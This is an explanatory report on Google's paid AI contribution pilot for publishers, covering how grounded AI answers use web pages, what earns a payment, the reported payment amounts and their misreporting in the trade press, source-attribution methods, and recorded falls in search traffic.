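# How much Google's AI contribution pilot pays publishers, and how they reacted

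## Google's AI answers and how publishers earn from search

The AI contribution pilot is a Google test programme that pays invited websites when their content contributes significantly to an AI-written answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. In late September 2026, The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported roughly 100 participants. According to Rijo's (2026) summary of that report for the advertising trade site PPC Land, *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, several small and midsize sites had received payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, while one early participant was earning more than $1 million a year. Whether such payments are large or small for a website depends on how much it earns from visitors sent by Google Search and how many of those visitors it loses to AI answers.

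### The three products

An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google shows above the links for some searches. Google introduced the feature in May 2024. In a public explainer, Google describes it as a way to get the gist of a complicated question and a "jumping off point" to links for people who want to learn more.

Sources differ on how many searches produce an Overview. Google's help page for website owners, *AI features and your website*, says that Overviews appear only when its systems determine that they add something to ordinary results, and that they often do not appear. *Google Search*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for children, says that AI answers appear at the top of most searches in the United States. The help page is the earlier document, and Google may have widened the feature since. Common Sense Media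 estimates that Google handles 14 billion searches a day, so even if only one in ten produced an Overview, there would be 1.4 billion Overviews a day.

AI Mode is Google's conversational search. A user types a question, gets an AI-written answer with links, and can then ask follow-up questions. AI Mode and AI Overviews may run on different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different text and links in each. A website that contributes to one answer may therefore be absent from the other.

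The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, which is separate from Search and competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users who ask it a question never see a page of search results.

### How grounding works

All three products can use grounding, which means giving a language model retrieved web pages to base its answer on. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without grounding, a model produces text from patterns it learned in training, so it may be out of date on recent events, and it sometimes invents facts. In its *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024), Google told a House of Lords committee that grounding reduces the chance of invention by connecting a model's output to sources of information.

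Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model first generates several related searches, such as one for the best herbicides for lawns and one for ways to remove weeds without chemicals, a step Google calls "query fan-out". Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch relevant, up-to-date pages from the Search index, its store of web pages. The model uses specific information in those pages to write its response, and Google shows clickable links to pages that support the text.

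A page can enter this process without special preparation if it is in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract beneath a link. The site's settings in Search Console, Google's free dashboard for website owners, must also allow the page to be used in the AI features.

The pages that influence an AI answer may differ from the pages it links to. This distinction matters for the pilot, which pays only for pages that influence what the model writes. According to Google's help page, its models identify additional supporting pages while generating a response. In November 2026, Google published a separate document on link selection, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which also covers accuracy checks and what site owners can do about misattribution. Schwartz (2026) covered the document for search marketers in *Google Explains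 How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

### From a click to advertising revenue

Many websites charge their readers nothing and live on advertising. For such a site, income from Google begins with a search referral, a visit that reaches the site through a click on a search result. The visitor opens one or more pages. Each page carries several advertisements, and each display of an advertisement counts as one ad impression. Advertisers commonly pay a price per thousand impressions. The site's revenue from search is therefore a product of four numbers:

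revenue = visits × pages per visit × ads per page × (price per thousand impressions ÷ 1,000)

Suppose a gardening site receives 100,000 visits from search in a month. The average visitor opens 1.5 pages, each page shows four advertisements, and the site keeps $5 for every thousand impressions. These figures are invented, and real sites differ widely on each one. The second column of numbers shows the same site after it loses a fifth of its search visits.

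| | Original month | A fifth fewer search visits |
|---|---|---|
| Search referrals | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Page views | 150,000 | 120,000 |
| Ad impressions | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| Advertising revenue | $3,000 | $2,400 |

Each visit is worth three cents, so the 20,000 missing visits cost the site $600. Revenue falls in proportion to visits if the other three numbers stay the same. The site's costs do not fall, because an article on lawn weeds takes as long to write for 80,000 readers as for 100,000. The calculation leaves out other things a visit can lead to, such as a newsletter sign-up, a paid subscription or a commission on a product the reader buys.

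Publishers that rely more on Google have more at stake. About a third of the traffic to the 100 largest publishers came from Google in April 2024, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb in Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google’s AI-generated search results*. Google supplied 32.5% of the New York Times's organic traffic (visits that a site does not pay for), or around 250 million visits, but 72% of Forbes's. If both lost a fifth of their visits from Google, the New York Times would lose about 6.5% of its organic traffic and Forbes more than 14%.

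### Why an answer on Google's own page can remove that income

A person who learns from an AI Overview how to treat a weedy lawn may have no reason to click on anything. The industry uses the term "zero-click search" for a search that ends without a click to any website. Even if a gardening site supplied the advice, it earns nothing from the search because the person never saw its page or ads.

Google can still earn from a search that its AI answers. In one demonstration, a search about removing a grass stain from jeans produced AI-written instructions, followed by advertisements for the laundry products Tide and OxiClean (Heinzl, 2024, *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results*). Before AI Overviews, a reader with that question would more often have had to open a website for full instructions, and would have seen that website's advertisements.

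In Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), Helen Havlak, the publisher of the technology news site The Verge, said that people visit sites less often when they see AI summaries, and that much of the decline in The Verge's traffic from Google had coincided with the rise of AI Overviews. The timing is weak evidence that AI Overviews caused the decline, since a site's search traffic also depends on the news, competition and changes to Google's rankings.

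Not every AI answer deprives a website of a visit. Some people would not have clicked anyway, because the snippet under an ordinary link had already told them enough, and others read the Overview and then follow one of its links. Google also maintains that people who use AI Overviews search more and visit a greater diversity of websites. More searching could in principle make up for a lower click-through rate, which is the percentage of a result's appearances that lead to a click. A result that Google shows 10,000 times at a click-through rate of 3% brings 300 visits. If the rate drops to 2%, Google has to show the result 15,000 times to bring the same 300, so searches would need to grow by half. Greater diversity can still leave established sites with fewer visits, because the same number of clicks can spread over more sites.

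The design of the links also matters, and Google has revised it repeatedly. In October 2024 it began to place links inside the text of AI Overviews. Rhiannon Bell, vice president of user experience for Search, said that in early tests these sent more traffic to websites than the previous design, which had links at the bottom. Those tests compared two Overview designs, and publishers would also want to know how either compares with a results page that has no Overview. In *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in both AI Overviews and AI Mode.

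### How the pilot became public

Google's first public position was that it would not share advertising revenue from AI Overviews with the publishers they cite. A spokesperson said so on 3 October 2024, Heinzl reported, as the company began showing ads in Overviews to all US users of its mobile app. Google took a similar position in testimony to British lawmakers. Digiday reported that the company was willing to pay for access to content but not for training on it, and that it would not define AI Overviews as a use of journalism that requires payment.

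In September 2026, one unnamed person close to Google told The Information that tests of the pilot had begun less than a year earlier, according to Rijo. Google did not announce the tests when they began.

The name surfaced on 13 April 2026, when Search Engine Roundtable, a site that covers search marketing, reported links to an "AI contribution pilot" in Google's support pages (*Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report*, 2026). The site had no screenshots, and nothing in its post suggested that anyone was being paid. It guessed that the pilot was a traffic report like one Microsoft offers for its Bing search engine, with counts of citations and cited pages. The guess was natural, since site owners mainly use Search Console to see how their pages perform in Search. In February, John Mueller of Google had said only that he had nothing to announce about such a report.

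Google came closer to disclosing the pilot in June 2026. In *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a post on the company's public policy site, Markham Erickson, its vice president for government affairs and public policy, wrote that Google was piloting "a new way to partner with websites" whose content makes AI responses fresher and more factual through grounding. The sentence did not name the pilot or mention money, although the passage was about "partnership and value-exchange models". Press Gazette, a British trade publication on journalism, reported that a Google policy paper contained nearly the same wording. In that paper, Google added that deals for specialised, non-public content were the most likely to be sustainable. Sites that publish openly, and whose pages Google can already retrieve, could reasonably take this as a sign that Google's plans to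 pay them were less certain.

The payments became public on 14 September 2026. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, an article in the media and marketing publication Digiday, that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, well beyond the news business, and that the offer had appealed more to small and midsize companies than to large ones. They drew on several industry sources and on screenshots of a Search Console panel that showed participants a monthly earnings figure. Google confirmed an early-stage "learning pilot" and referred the reporters to its June post, which ties Erickson's sentence to the programme. On the same day, Schwartz (2026) described the feature in *Google tests paying publishers for using its content in AI Mode*, a Search Engine Land article, as a test with a limited number of publishers.

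It is unclear from these reports whether Google has reversed its 2024 position. The spokesperson had ruled out sharing advertising revenue, while the pilot pays for contributions to answers. The Search Console panel did not show how Google calculates the monthly figure, so participants could not tell whether advertising income affects it.

The payment amounts became public on 29 September, when The Information reported them, citing people familiar with the tests. Trade sites relayed the report within two days. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted several passages at length on 30 September, and *Google AI Pilot Pays Some Sites Under 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Southern, 2026) followed in Search Engine Journal on 1 October. The payment figures in these pieces all come from The Information, so the later coverage does not independently confirm them.

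Google also runs a separate scheme with a similar name, the News AI pilot programme, in which it pays news publishers for enhanced content rights and special methods of delivery, and works with them on experimental AI features. Erickson counted more than 200 publications in it in June, and by 15 October the number had reached 400, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). Google's older arrangements are larger. It pays more than 5,500 European publications for the display of press content in Search, and more than 2,800 partners through Google News Showcase. Being in any of these programmes does not show that a publisher takes part in the AI contribution pilot.

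## What Google's documents say earns a payment

Google sets out the rules of the pilot in a help page that only participants can open. The wording is public because Davies and Guaglione had a copy for their September report. *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduced the main passages the same day, but Schwartz could not open the page, so both accounts rest on one copy. Google has confirmed that the pilot exists, so there is little reason to doubt that the copy is genuine, but the company could change the page without outsiders noticing.

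### From invitation to bank transfer

Google chooses which publishers to invite to the pilot. An invited publisher sees a welcome screen in Search Console and must accept the Program Terms before it can earn anything. The wording implies that Google pays nothing for contributions a publisher's site made before the publisher accepted.

After that, the site's pages can earn money whenever they meet the pilot's test. A panel labelled "AI contribution" shows the monthly earnings and some history. Participants can also check the status of transfers to their bank account.

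The transfer may be smaller than the dashboard figure, which the help page describes as an estimate, because of tax or because some countries have a payment threshold. The threshold is a minimum balance that a site must reach before it is paid. In a hypothetical case where the threshold is $100 and a site accrues $30 a month, the first transfer would come after four months. Rijo observed that the threshold matters most to sites that accrue very little.

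A participant can cancel at any time in its Search Console settings. Cancelling affects only the payments. A site that wants to keep its pages out of Google's AI answers in Search has to use a different setting, the Search generative AI control.

### The generation phase

A page earns money only if it "contributes significantly to the creation of AI-generated responses", according to the help page that Schwartz reproduced. Google ties this test to the generation phase, when retrieved pages influence what the model writes. A page does not qualify if Google uses it only after generating the response, to confirm a fact or supply a link.

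The rule also covers only responses that users see in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. Erickson mentioned that Google also grounds answers in the Vertex API, a service other companies use to build on Google's models, but the help page does not list it among the products for which Google pays publishers.

Suppose someone asks AI Mode how to clear moss from a shaded lawn. Google retrieves a post by a gardening blogger who has compared several treatments, and the model uses it to recommend applying iron sulphate in early spring and raking out the dead moss two weeks later. Google's systems then check the timing against a university's lawn care page, and finally add a link to a garden centre's page with similar advice.

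| Page | Role in the answer | Does the reader see a link? | Can it earn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening blog | The model writes the advice from it | No | Yes |
| University page | Confirms the timing afterwards | No | No |
| Garden centre page | Supplies a link afterwards | Yes | No |

The blog earns a payment if Google judges its contribution significant. The university's page may be the most reliable of the three, but it earns nothing because Google consulted it only after the advice was written. The page could also have earned a payment if the model had used it while writing.

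Google's models also search for supporting pages while they write, so some links may come from the generation phase and others from a later step. A publisher can't tell from a finished answer which kind of link it has received.

### Why the pilot does not pay for citations

People outside the pilot have often assumed that it pays publishers for being cited, as Search Engine Roundtable did in April. In late September, Schwartz still gave the sources Google cites as an example of what the payments depend on. Rijo pointed out that these descriptions do not match the help page well.

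They are wrong because a citation is not enough to earn a payment, as the garden centre's page shows, and the rule does not require one, so the blog could earn without a visible link. The Information came closer to the document when it described Google as paying publishers for how much their content contributes. Citations and contributions probably overlap a good deal, since a page that supplied the advice is a natural one to link to, but a publisher who counts its links in AI answers is not measuring what Google pays for.

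Search Console has a report that counts links, but it is separate from the pilot. According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, a help page for website owners, the report records an impression when a user sees a link to the site in one of Search's AI features. If two results from one site appear in the same feature, the chart counts one impression. Owners can break the numbers down by page, country, date and device, and download them. The earnings panel shows only one sum for the month.

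Dividing a site's earnings by its AI impressions does not give a price that Google pays, because the two figures cover different things. Suppose a site had 10,000 AI impressions in a month and earned $20, which works out to $2 per thousand impressions. The 10,000 impressions can include links that Google added after generation, which earn nothing. The $20 can include payment for contributions that never received a link, and for contributions to answers in the Gemini app, which the impressions report does not cover.

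The owner cannot trace the $20 to particular articles either, because the panel displays only the total. Google's help page for the pilot refers to earnings that a site's pages accrue, which suggests that Google keeps some tally by page.

### What Google has not disclosed

Google has not disclosed what counts as a significant contribution, how much it pays for one, or how it calculates the payment for a month of contributions.

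The help page does not define "significantly", so it is unclear whether a page earns anything if it supplies one sentence of a ten-sentence answer, or a fact that four other retrieved pages also contain. Erickson's June post does not clarify much, since it only replaces "contributes significantly" with "meaningfully contributes". A page that confirms a fact would seem to serve the factuality mentioned in the post, but the help page excludes it. The June wording is therefore at best a loose description of what earns money.

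Davies and Guaglione reported that payments depend more on value than on raw usage, but they did not report how Google measures value. It could mean how much a page improves the answer, how useful the answer is to the person who asked, or how much advertising income the search brings in. These measures would produce very different payments. For example, a good page may improve an answer about moss as much as one about mortgages, but only the mortgage question attracts expensive advertising.

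The formula matters because different payment arrangements can produce the same earnings figure. A site that makes 2,000 qualifying contributions in a month would earn $20 if Google paid one cent for each. It would also earn $20 if Google divided a fixed pot of $10,000 among a million contributions from all participants. If the total doubled to two million the next month while the site's contributions stayed the same, the site would still earn $20 under the per-contribution fee but only $10 from the fixed pot. The owner could not tell from the panel which arrangement applied or why the figure had fallen. Participants have complained about changes they cannot explain.

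Google sets the payment in advance in Extended News Previews, another programme that publishers can join through Search Console. It pays European press publishers a licence fee to show snippets and thumbnails that copyright law may cover. According to Google's *The Extended News Previews Program*, the agreement fixes an annual amount, which Google pays in equal monthly instalments. Publishers typically have to give 30 days' notice to leave, whereas participants in the pilot can cancel at any time.

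Google is not alone in keeping its payment rules secret. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reviewed the compensation that AI search companies had begun to promise and found the rules opaque, with no clear evidence that payments depended on a source's relevance to the answer.

### Two ways to credit a source

Google's method for measuring contributions is unknown. Researchers have published methods for dividing the credit for an AI answer among the pages used to produce it. Two of the best known, leave-one-out and the Shapley value, can give opposite results for the same page.

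Both start from a score for the quality of an answer. Let U be the score of the model's answer when it is given a set of pages, minus the score when it is given none. In experiments, a second language model often grades the answers.

Leave-one-out removes one page, has the model answer again and measures the loss:

leave-one-out credit of a page = U(all pages) − U(all pages except this one)

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper in game theory on how to divide the proceeds of joint work. Imagine that the pages arrive one at a time and that someone notes how much each raises the score on arrival. A page's credit is its average gain over every possible order of arrival:

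Shapley credit of a page = average over all orders of [U(earlier pages plus this one) − U(earlier pages)]

Suppose an answer is worth 1 and needs a single fact. In one case, two duplicate pages contain the fact, and either would be enough. In the other, only one page contains it.

| | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two duplicate pages | 1 − 1 = 0 | (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = ½ |
| Sole source | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

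If Google removed either duplicate, the other would still supply the fact, so each gets 0 under leave-one-out. Under the Shapley value, whichever duplicate is added first gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each averages one half. The sole source gets 1 under both methods.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) argues against leave-one-out using a similar case, with a third document that contributes nothing. Leave-one-out gives this document the same zero as the two good ones, and a company that relied on those scores and dropped both duplicates would lose the whole answer. The Shapley value avoids this because its credits always add up to the total score. It also gives equal credit to interchangeable pages and none to a page that never improves the answer, and a page's credits from separate answers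 can be added together. Patel and colleagues note that it is the only rule with all these properties.

Documents that a system retrieves for one query tend to overlap, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). Repetition within a long document causes a related problem when researchers cover the passage that holds a fact and check whether the model's answer changes. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) explains that if the fact appears a second time, the answer may not change, and the test then misses the model's dependence on that fact.

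Most overlap is partial, so Patel and colleagues break an answer into key points and have a language model score how well each page supports each point. Suppose two pages score 0.6 and 1.0 on the same point. They split the first 0.6 equally, and the better page also gets the remaining 0.4, so the weaker page ends up with 0.3 and the better one with 0.7. Leave-one-out would give the better page 0.4 and the weaker one nothing.

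The main argument for leave-one-out is that it takes less computation. It needs one extra answer for each page, so eight for an answer that uses eight pages. An exact Shapley calculation needs an answer for every combination of pages, which is 255 for eight pages and more than a million for twenty. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares the two methods and finds leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computing power is scarce, though not the most accurate. Approximating the Shapley value also reduces the computation. Patel and colleagues' key-point method used less than 6% of the text processing of the full calculation in their tests, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan group similar documents and split each group's credit evenly.

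A company could also skip such calculations and divide the money equally among an answer's sources, or in proportion to their relevance to the query. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested both rules on summaries of Amazon reviews, using 24 products, two queries for each and eight reviews per summary. Equal shares differed from the Shapley credits by more than 150% on average, and relevance-weighted shares by more than 30%. These differences are errors only if the Shapley value is the fair standard, but they show that the choice of rule can change a source's share severalfold.

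Under either leave-one-out or the Shapley value, a page's earnings depend on what other sites have published. If ten sites carry interchangeable pages on a popular film, each gets one tenth of the credit under the Shapley value and none under leave-one-out. If Google also required a credit of at least 0.2, none of the ten would earn anything under either method, while the only site with a guide to an obscure game would still receive full credit. This example shows how a contribution rule could favour subjects with few competing sources, but it is not evidence that Google uses either method or that competition explains why anime and gaming sites reportedly earn more than others.

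A page's total credit also depends on how many questions it helps answer. A page that is the only source shaping 100 answers a month gets 100 units of Shapley credit, while one that gets a tenth of the credit for each of 5,000 answers gets 500.

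## What participants say they have been paid

Google has not published payment amounts. The available figures, which Alix Coutures and Catherine Perloff collected for The Information, come from participants and other people who know about the pilot. The figures range from less than $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year.

### The reported amounts

The passages that Schwartz quoted show which publishers each figure covers and who supplied it.

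| Reported figure | Publishers it covers | Period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 paid publishers | The whole pilot | Late September 2026 | People familiar with the tests |
| Less than 0.1% of advertising revenue | Several small to midsize blogs and websites | Not stated | People familiar with the payouts |
| Less than $1,000 | Smaller sites, number not stated | Several months | People familiar with the programme |
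| About $50,000 to $60,000 | One publisher that joined a few months earlier | Since joining | The publisher |
| More than $1 million a year | One publisher that joined early | A yearly rate | People familiar with the programme |

The amounts cover different periods, so they are hard to compare directly. The top earner's rate of $1 million a year is about $83,000 a month. If "a few months" and "several months" both mean four, the recent entrant earned between $12,500 and $15,000 a month, and each of the smaller sites earned less than $250. That would make the top earner's rate more than five times the recent entrant's and over 300 times that of any smaller site.

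The $50,000 to $60,000 figure is the only amount a publisher has given for its own payments. That publisher could presumably see its exact earnings in the Search Console panel, and it may have given a range to keep Google from identifying it.

The same publisher said the money was a small part of its business, while people familiar with the programme described the $1 million as a larger share of the top earner's revenue. Neither gave a percentage. Both were referring to overall business or revenue, which may include subscriptions, events or commissions as well as advertising. The 0.1% figure is not directly comparable because it is a payment share, meaning a site's pilot earnings divided by its advertising revenue over the same period.

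Payments also seem to depend on subject matter. Rijo relays from The Information's report that sites on niche subjects with committed readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, adds that these subjects have less competing coverage. The claim comes without an amount, and it is unclear whether "more" means more dollars or a larger share of revenue. A gaming site could earn more dollars just because it has more pages and its readers search more often. Nobody has reported what the top earner publishes, so we can't assume it is an anime or gaming site.

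Participants also told The Information that their payments rise and fall from month to month without explanation. The published accounts do not give the size of these changes. In a video recap on 30 September, Schwartz imagined a site that received $500 one month, a few thousand dollars the next and $10 after that. Rijo points out that these figures were hypothetical, so they are not evidence of what any participant was paid.

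### How 0.1% became a figure for every participant

The Information gave its percentage for "several small to midsize blogs and websites". Schwartz wrote in a headline the next morning that Google was paying about 100 publishers 0.1% of ad revenue, which extends the figure to the whole pilot. The article's opening paragraph also changed "less than" to "about". In the video, Schwartz said participants received a tenth of 1% on average. Southern's headline was closer to the original, limiting the figure to "some sites".

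Abu-Fadel still applied the figure only to small and midsize publishers, but changed "less than" 0.1% of advertising revenue to "roughly" 0.1%. The Media Copilot, which published the piece, drafts such articles with AI before its editors revise them. The change in wording matters because, for a site with $2 million in advertising revenue, roughly 0.1% is around $2,000, while less than 0.1% could be $1,900 or $19.

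The top earner shows why the percentage cannot cover everyone. Since the payment share is earnings divided by advertising revenue, the revenue that a given share implies is

advertising revenue = pilot earnings ÷ payment share

If $1 million is 0.1% of the total, the total is $1,000,000 ÷ 0.001, or $1 billion a year. A share below 0.1% would require a larger total. Schwartz tried the same calculation on air and got hundreds of millions of dollars, which Rijo corrected to $1 billion.

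The payment's true share of the publisher's advertising revenue is unknown, but the people who described the payment to The Information said that it was a bigger slice. A share of several per cent would fit that description better than 0.1%. At 5%, for example, the publisher would have $20 million in advertising revenue, whereas at 0.1% it would have $1 billion. A publisher with $1 billion would not be small or midsize, and it would have little reason to regard $1 million as a meaningful part of its income.

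The 0.1% figure compares each site's payment with that site's own advertising income from all its pages and visitors. Shortened to "Google pays 0.1% of ad revenue", it can also be misread as meaning that Google shares 0.1% of its own advertising revenue. The published wording of Google's help page does not set payments as a percentage of anyone's advertising revenue.

### Yearly rates mistaken for totals

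Schwartz's article also conflated two groups of participants. It described one publisher as having a $1 million deal but earning less than $1,000 over several months. According to the passage from The Information that Schwartz quoted directly below, one publisher is earning more than $1 million a year, while smaller sites have earned less than $1,000. The word "deal" is also misleading because it suggests a negotiated sum, while the quoted passage describes the publisher's earnings.

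Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) reports that the top earner is making more than $1 million "over a year". The pilot had been running for less than a year, so no participant could have received a full year of payments. Keys (2026) wrote in *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search* that at least one large publication had already earned more than $1 million. That could be true if the publisher's rate is well above $1 million a year, but it does not follow from the "over a year" wording. At exactly $1 million a year, a publisher would have earned about $667,000 after eight months in the pilot.

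A yearly rate may also be based on only a few months of payments, which matters when payments vary widely. For example, if a publisher earned $40,000, $120,000 and $90,000 in three consecutive months, its $250,000 total would work out to $1 million a year. Multiplying the best month by twelve would give $1.44 million, and multiplying the worst would give $480,000. The Information's sources may have used a longer record or a contractual estimate, but the quoted passage doesn't include their method.

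Keys changed three other details. Keys wrote that several smaller publications were earning $50,000 to $60,000, where The Information described one publisher. The article also gives the payments of under $1,000 as monthly amounts, although the original figure covers several months. A site that received $900 over six months, for example, earned $150 a month. Finally, Keys presented the pilot as a way to pay larger news publishers, which does not match the mix of companies Davies and Guaglione had described.

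### What the figures imply about the sites

If a site received $500 and that was less than 0.1% of its advertising revenue, it earned more than $500,000 from advertising in the same period. If that period was four months, the site was earning more than $1.5 million a year from advertising. "Small to midsize" can therefore include businesses with several employees, for which a $500 payment would be negligible.

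The table gives the advertising revenue that goes with different payments and shares. The revenue covers the same period as the payment.

| Pilot earnings | Share of 0.1% | Share of 1% | Share of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $50 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| $1 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $20 million |

The smaller sites' advertising revenue cannbe calculated from the reported limits of $1,000 and 0.1%, because both are upper limits. Dividing one by the other gives about $1 million, but a site that received $10 and has slightly more than $10,000 in advertising revenue is within both limits, as is a site that received $900 and has $5 million.

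The two descriptions may not refer to the same sites. The Information attached the percentage to "several small to midsize blogs and websites" and the dollar amount to "smaller sites". A payment that is small in dollars can be large as a share of ad revenue, and vice versa. For example, a hobby site that received $900 over six months and made $20,000 from advertising in that time would have a payment equal to 4.5% of its ad revenue, which its owner might well notice. The pilot may or may not include sites like this.

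The choice of period can also change a payment share. Suppose a site earned $300 from the pilot and $100,000 from advertising over the same three months, a payment share of 0.3%. Dividing the $300 by a full year's advertising revenue of $400,000 would instead give 0.075%, and the site would appear to be below the 0.1% line. The quoted passage does not specify which period the sources used. People who know a site's accounts would probably use the same period for both figures, but someone speaking roughly to a reporter could compare a few months of payments with an annual budget.

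The percentage also depends on which advertising revenue the payment is compared with. If a site earns $500,000 from advertising and receives $400 from the pilot, the payment equals 0.08% of its advertising revenue. If 40% of that revenue comes from visitors who arrive through search, the payment equals 0.2% of the search portion. The second percentage would be higher for a site that gets most of its readers from newsletters or social media.

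### Why there is no average or total

The report describes payments to two individual publishers and an unspecified number of smaller ones, out of about 100. It does not show what the rest earned.

Suppose the top earner receives exactly $1 million a year, the recent entrant earned $55,000 in four months (a rate of $165,000 a year), and 20 small sites receive $1,000 a year each. That leaves 78 publishers. The table shows the results if each of them receives $1,000 a year and if each receives $50,000.

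| | 78 publishers at $1,000 | 78 publishers at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the pilot | about $1.3 million a year | about $5.1 million a year |
| Average payment | about $12,600 | about $50,900 |
| Median payment | $1,000 | $50,000 |

Both versions are consistent with the reported dollar amounts, but their totals differ by a factor of four and their median payments by a factor of fifty. In the version with low payments, one publisher receives nearly four fifths of the money, so the average is a poor measure of what a typical participant gets.

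If the highest reported rate is right and continues for a year, Google will pay participants at least $1 million in total that year. The reported amounts don't set a useful upper limit on that total. The publisher earning more than $1 million a year is the top earner among those whose payments people described to The Information, but no report has established that it is the highest paid in the pilot.

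### How reliable the amounts are

The figures have less support than the number of articles suggests. Keys, Slashdot and Abu-Fadel depend on The Information, as the first trade sites did. *Here's how much Google is testing paying web publishers* (Schoon, 2026) attributes the figures to "a new report". If a source misremembered an amount, all of this coverage would repeat the mistake.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, may have interviewed publishers itself, but Abu-Fadel does not credit it with a payment amount from any such interviews. Abu-Fadel writes that Ars cited The Information for the number of publishers, but also that publishers "told Ars" they found it confusing to track their earnings from month to month. That complaint more likely came from The Information too, since participants had made much the same point there and Abu-Fadel's article is imprecise about attribution elsewhere.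 For instance, it says small and midsize publishers told The Information about the 0.1%, while the original credits people familiar with the payouts.

Davies and Guaglione provide the best independent support, because their article appeared two weeks before The Information's. Their unconfirmed count of at least dozens of publishers approached by Google is compatible with about 100 paid participants, although those approached did not necessarily join. Two anonymous executives also told them that the early payments were very small, with one comparing them to advertising revenue, according to Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026).

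That is consistent with the low payment shares but does not confirm the 0.1% figure. One of the executives complained that the amounts were too low to make joining worthwhile. That person may have been outside the pilot, with no access to an earnings panel, and judging an offer or what others had said about it. The executives may also be among the people who later spoke to The Information, so the two reports may overlap.

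Anonymity is normal in reporting on business terms, and participants who depend on Google for visitors have good reason to want it, but it prevents readers from judging what a source knows and wants. A person who can state a site's pilot earnings as a share of its advertising revenue probably works for the site or for a company that sells its advertising. That person may be well informed and still want the payments to look small, since publicity about low payments could push Google to raise them. Someone on Google's side would have the opposite interest. The Information's phrase "people familiar with the program" could describe either.

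The participants are also unrepresentative, because the pilot is by invitation and, according to Rijo, several larger publishers declined in the hope of a better offer. The amounts are therefore a poor guide to what Google would pay a large newspaper, or a typical website if it opened the pilot to everyone. Any participants who left because their payments were too low would also be missing from the group, though sites have little to gain by leaving, because their pages can still appear in AI answers after they cancel.

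Within this group, reporters heard only about publishers that someone was willing to discuss. Very high and very low payments are more interesting to talk about than ordinary ones, so the reported payments may be more spread out than the actual ones, and may leave out a large number of publishers in the middle that received a few thousand dollars.

No outside body has audited the payments. A dated screenshot of the earnings panel or a bank record could verify one participant's amount, and Davies and Guaglione did see screenshots of the panel. The quoted passages from The Information attribute the amounts to people and do not mention documents. They also don't specify whether "earned" means the estimate on the panel or the money transferred. A small site still below its payment threshold might therefore have "earned" a sum without receiving any of it.

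The wide spread between participants is fairly secure, because even half the top earner's reported rate would be far above $1,000 over several months. The 0.1% figure is less certain, because a site with a true share of 0.3% would be above that threshold, and the choice of period alone could explain the difference.

The amounts also date from late September 2026. No newer ones appear to have come out by early December, and Google could have changed its rates or invited more publishers since September.

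## Search traffic recorded by publishers and analytics firms

Publishers and analytics firms have recorded falls in traffic from Google Search since early 2025. The falls range from 7% in one quarter to 70% in two years, partly because the sources cover different sites, periods and kinds of traffic.

### The projected halving in Britain

The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, commissioned the firm DJB Strategies to study eight large publishing groups. The study covered 147 domains and 10.8 billion pageviews over six months. The AOP's managing director, Reeves (2026), reported in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* that organic referrals from Google Search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. At that pace, Google would deliver half as many pageviews by the third quarter of 2027.

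The arithmetic is correct. After a quarterly fall of 7.1%, 92.9% of the traffic remains, so the number of quarters n until half remains follows from

0.929ⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.929 ≈ 9.4

The AOP's count starts in the first quarter of 2025, more than a year before it published the study in July 2026. At the AOP's rate of 7.1% a quarter, 36% of the early-2025 traffic would already have gone by the third quarter of 2026. Counting from publication instead would make it seem that traffic will halve in about a year, which would take a fall of 16% a quarter. In an October article on the pilot, Abu-Fadel cited the 7.1% alongside the payments without dating it, so readers could mistake it for a recent loss.

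The projection's main weakness is that it extends a single change, from winter to spring, over ten quarters. Referrals to travel content rose by 22% and to sport by 37% in the same months, which may reflect holiday planning and the sporting calendar. Comparing the spring with the previous spring would have removed most of any seasonal effect. Digital Content Next, an American trade body, made a year-on-year comparison for 19 of its members over eight weeks in May and June 2025, and Digiday reported a median fall of 10%. The AOP's quarterly rate of decline is equivalent to about 25% a year.

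Both studies found smaller losses in news. The median fall in the American survey was 7% for 12 news brands and 14% for seven non-news brands. In Britain, news publishers lost about 5% in the quarter, while consumer and business-to-business publishers lost 18%, which would halve their traffic in three and a half quarters if it continued. Referrals to how-to guides fell by more than 20%, and to food and drink how-tos by 54%, but referrals to opinion pieces rose by 4%. This pattern would be expected if AI answers were responsible, because a summary replaces instructions more easily than a columnist's argument. The figures for specialist content are more relevant to the pilot, which includes blogs and niche sites, although Reeves cautions that the sample does not represent small publishers.

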